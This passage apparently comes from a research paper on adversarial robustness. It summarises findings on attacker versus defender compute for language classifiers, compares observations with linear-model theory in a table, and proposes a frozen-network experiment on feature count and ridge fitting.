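Howe and colleagues found that the attacker had the advantage when model size was fixed. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and a few kinds of attack. The comparison also depends on how many texts the attacker wants to alter,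 because the attacker needs computing power for each text, while the defender trains the model only once.

### Agreement with the linear results

The table sorts the main observations by how they bear on the linear models.

| Observation | Related linear result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks computed from the kernel fool wide two-layer networks | Networks with fixed features act as minimum-norm fits | Matches |
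| Training on random strings gives weak protection against chosen ones | Random perturbations are much weaker than worst-case ones | Matches by analogy |
| Robust image models lose clean accuracy | Robust regression has a price in clean accuracy | Matches in direction |
| Keeping only the robust parts of an image kernel does not give a good classifier | The same step works in the faint-feature model | Contradicts |
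| Wider image networks are more robust after ordinary training | Extra raw inputs can increase brittleness | Contradicts only a general rule that more parameters do harm |
| Larger language models are sometimes more robust and sometimes less | None, since the attacks have no norm bound and every model is overparameterised | No test |
| Larger models cope better with masks, edits or unusual tokens | None, since nobody searches for the worst change | No test |

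A direct test would be to freeze one pretrained network and train linear classifiers on growing numbers of its features, from fewer features than examples to many more. The experimenter would fit each classifier with and without a ridge penalty, then attack the input under both l2 and l-infinity limits. Because the network is frozen, any change in robust accuracy would come from the number of features and the fitting rule.
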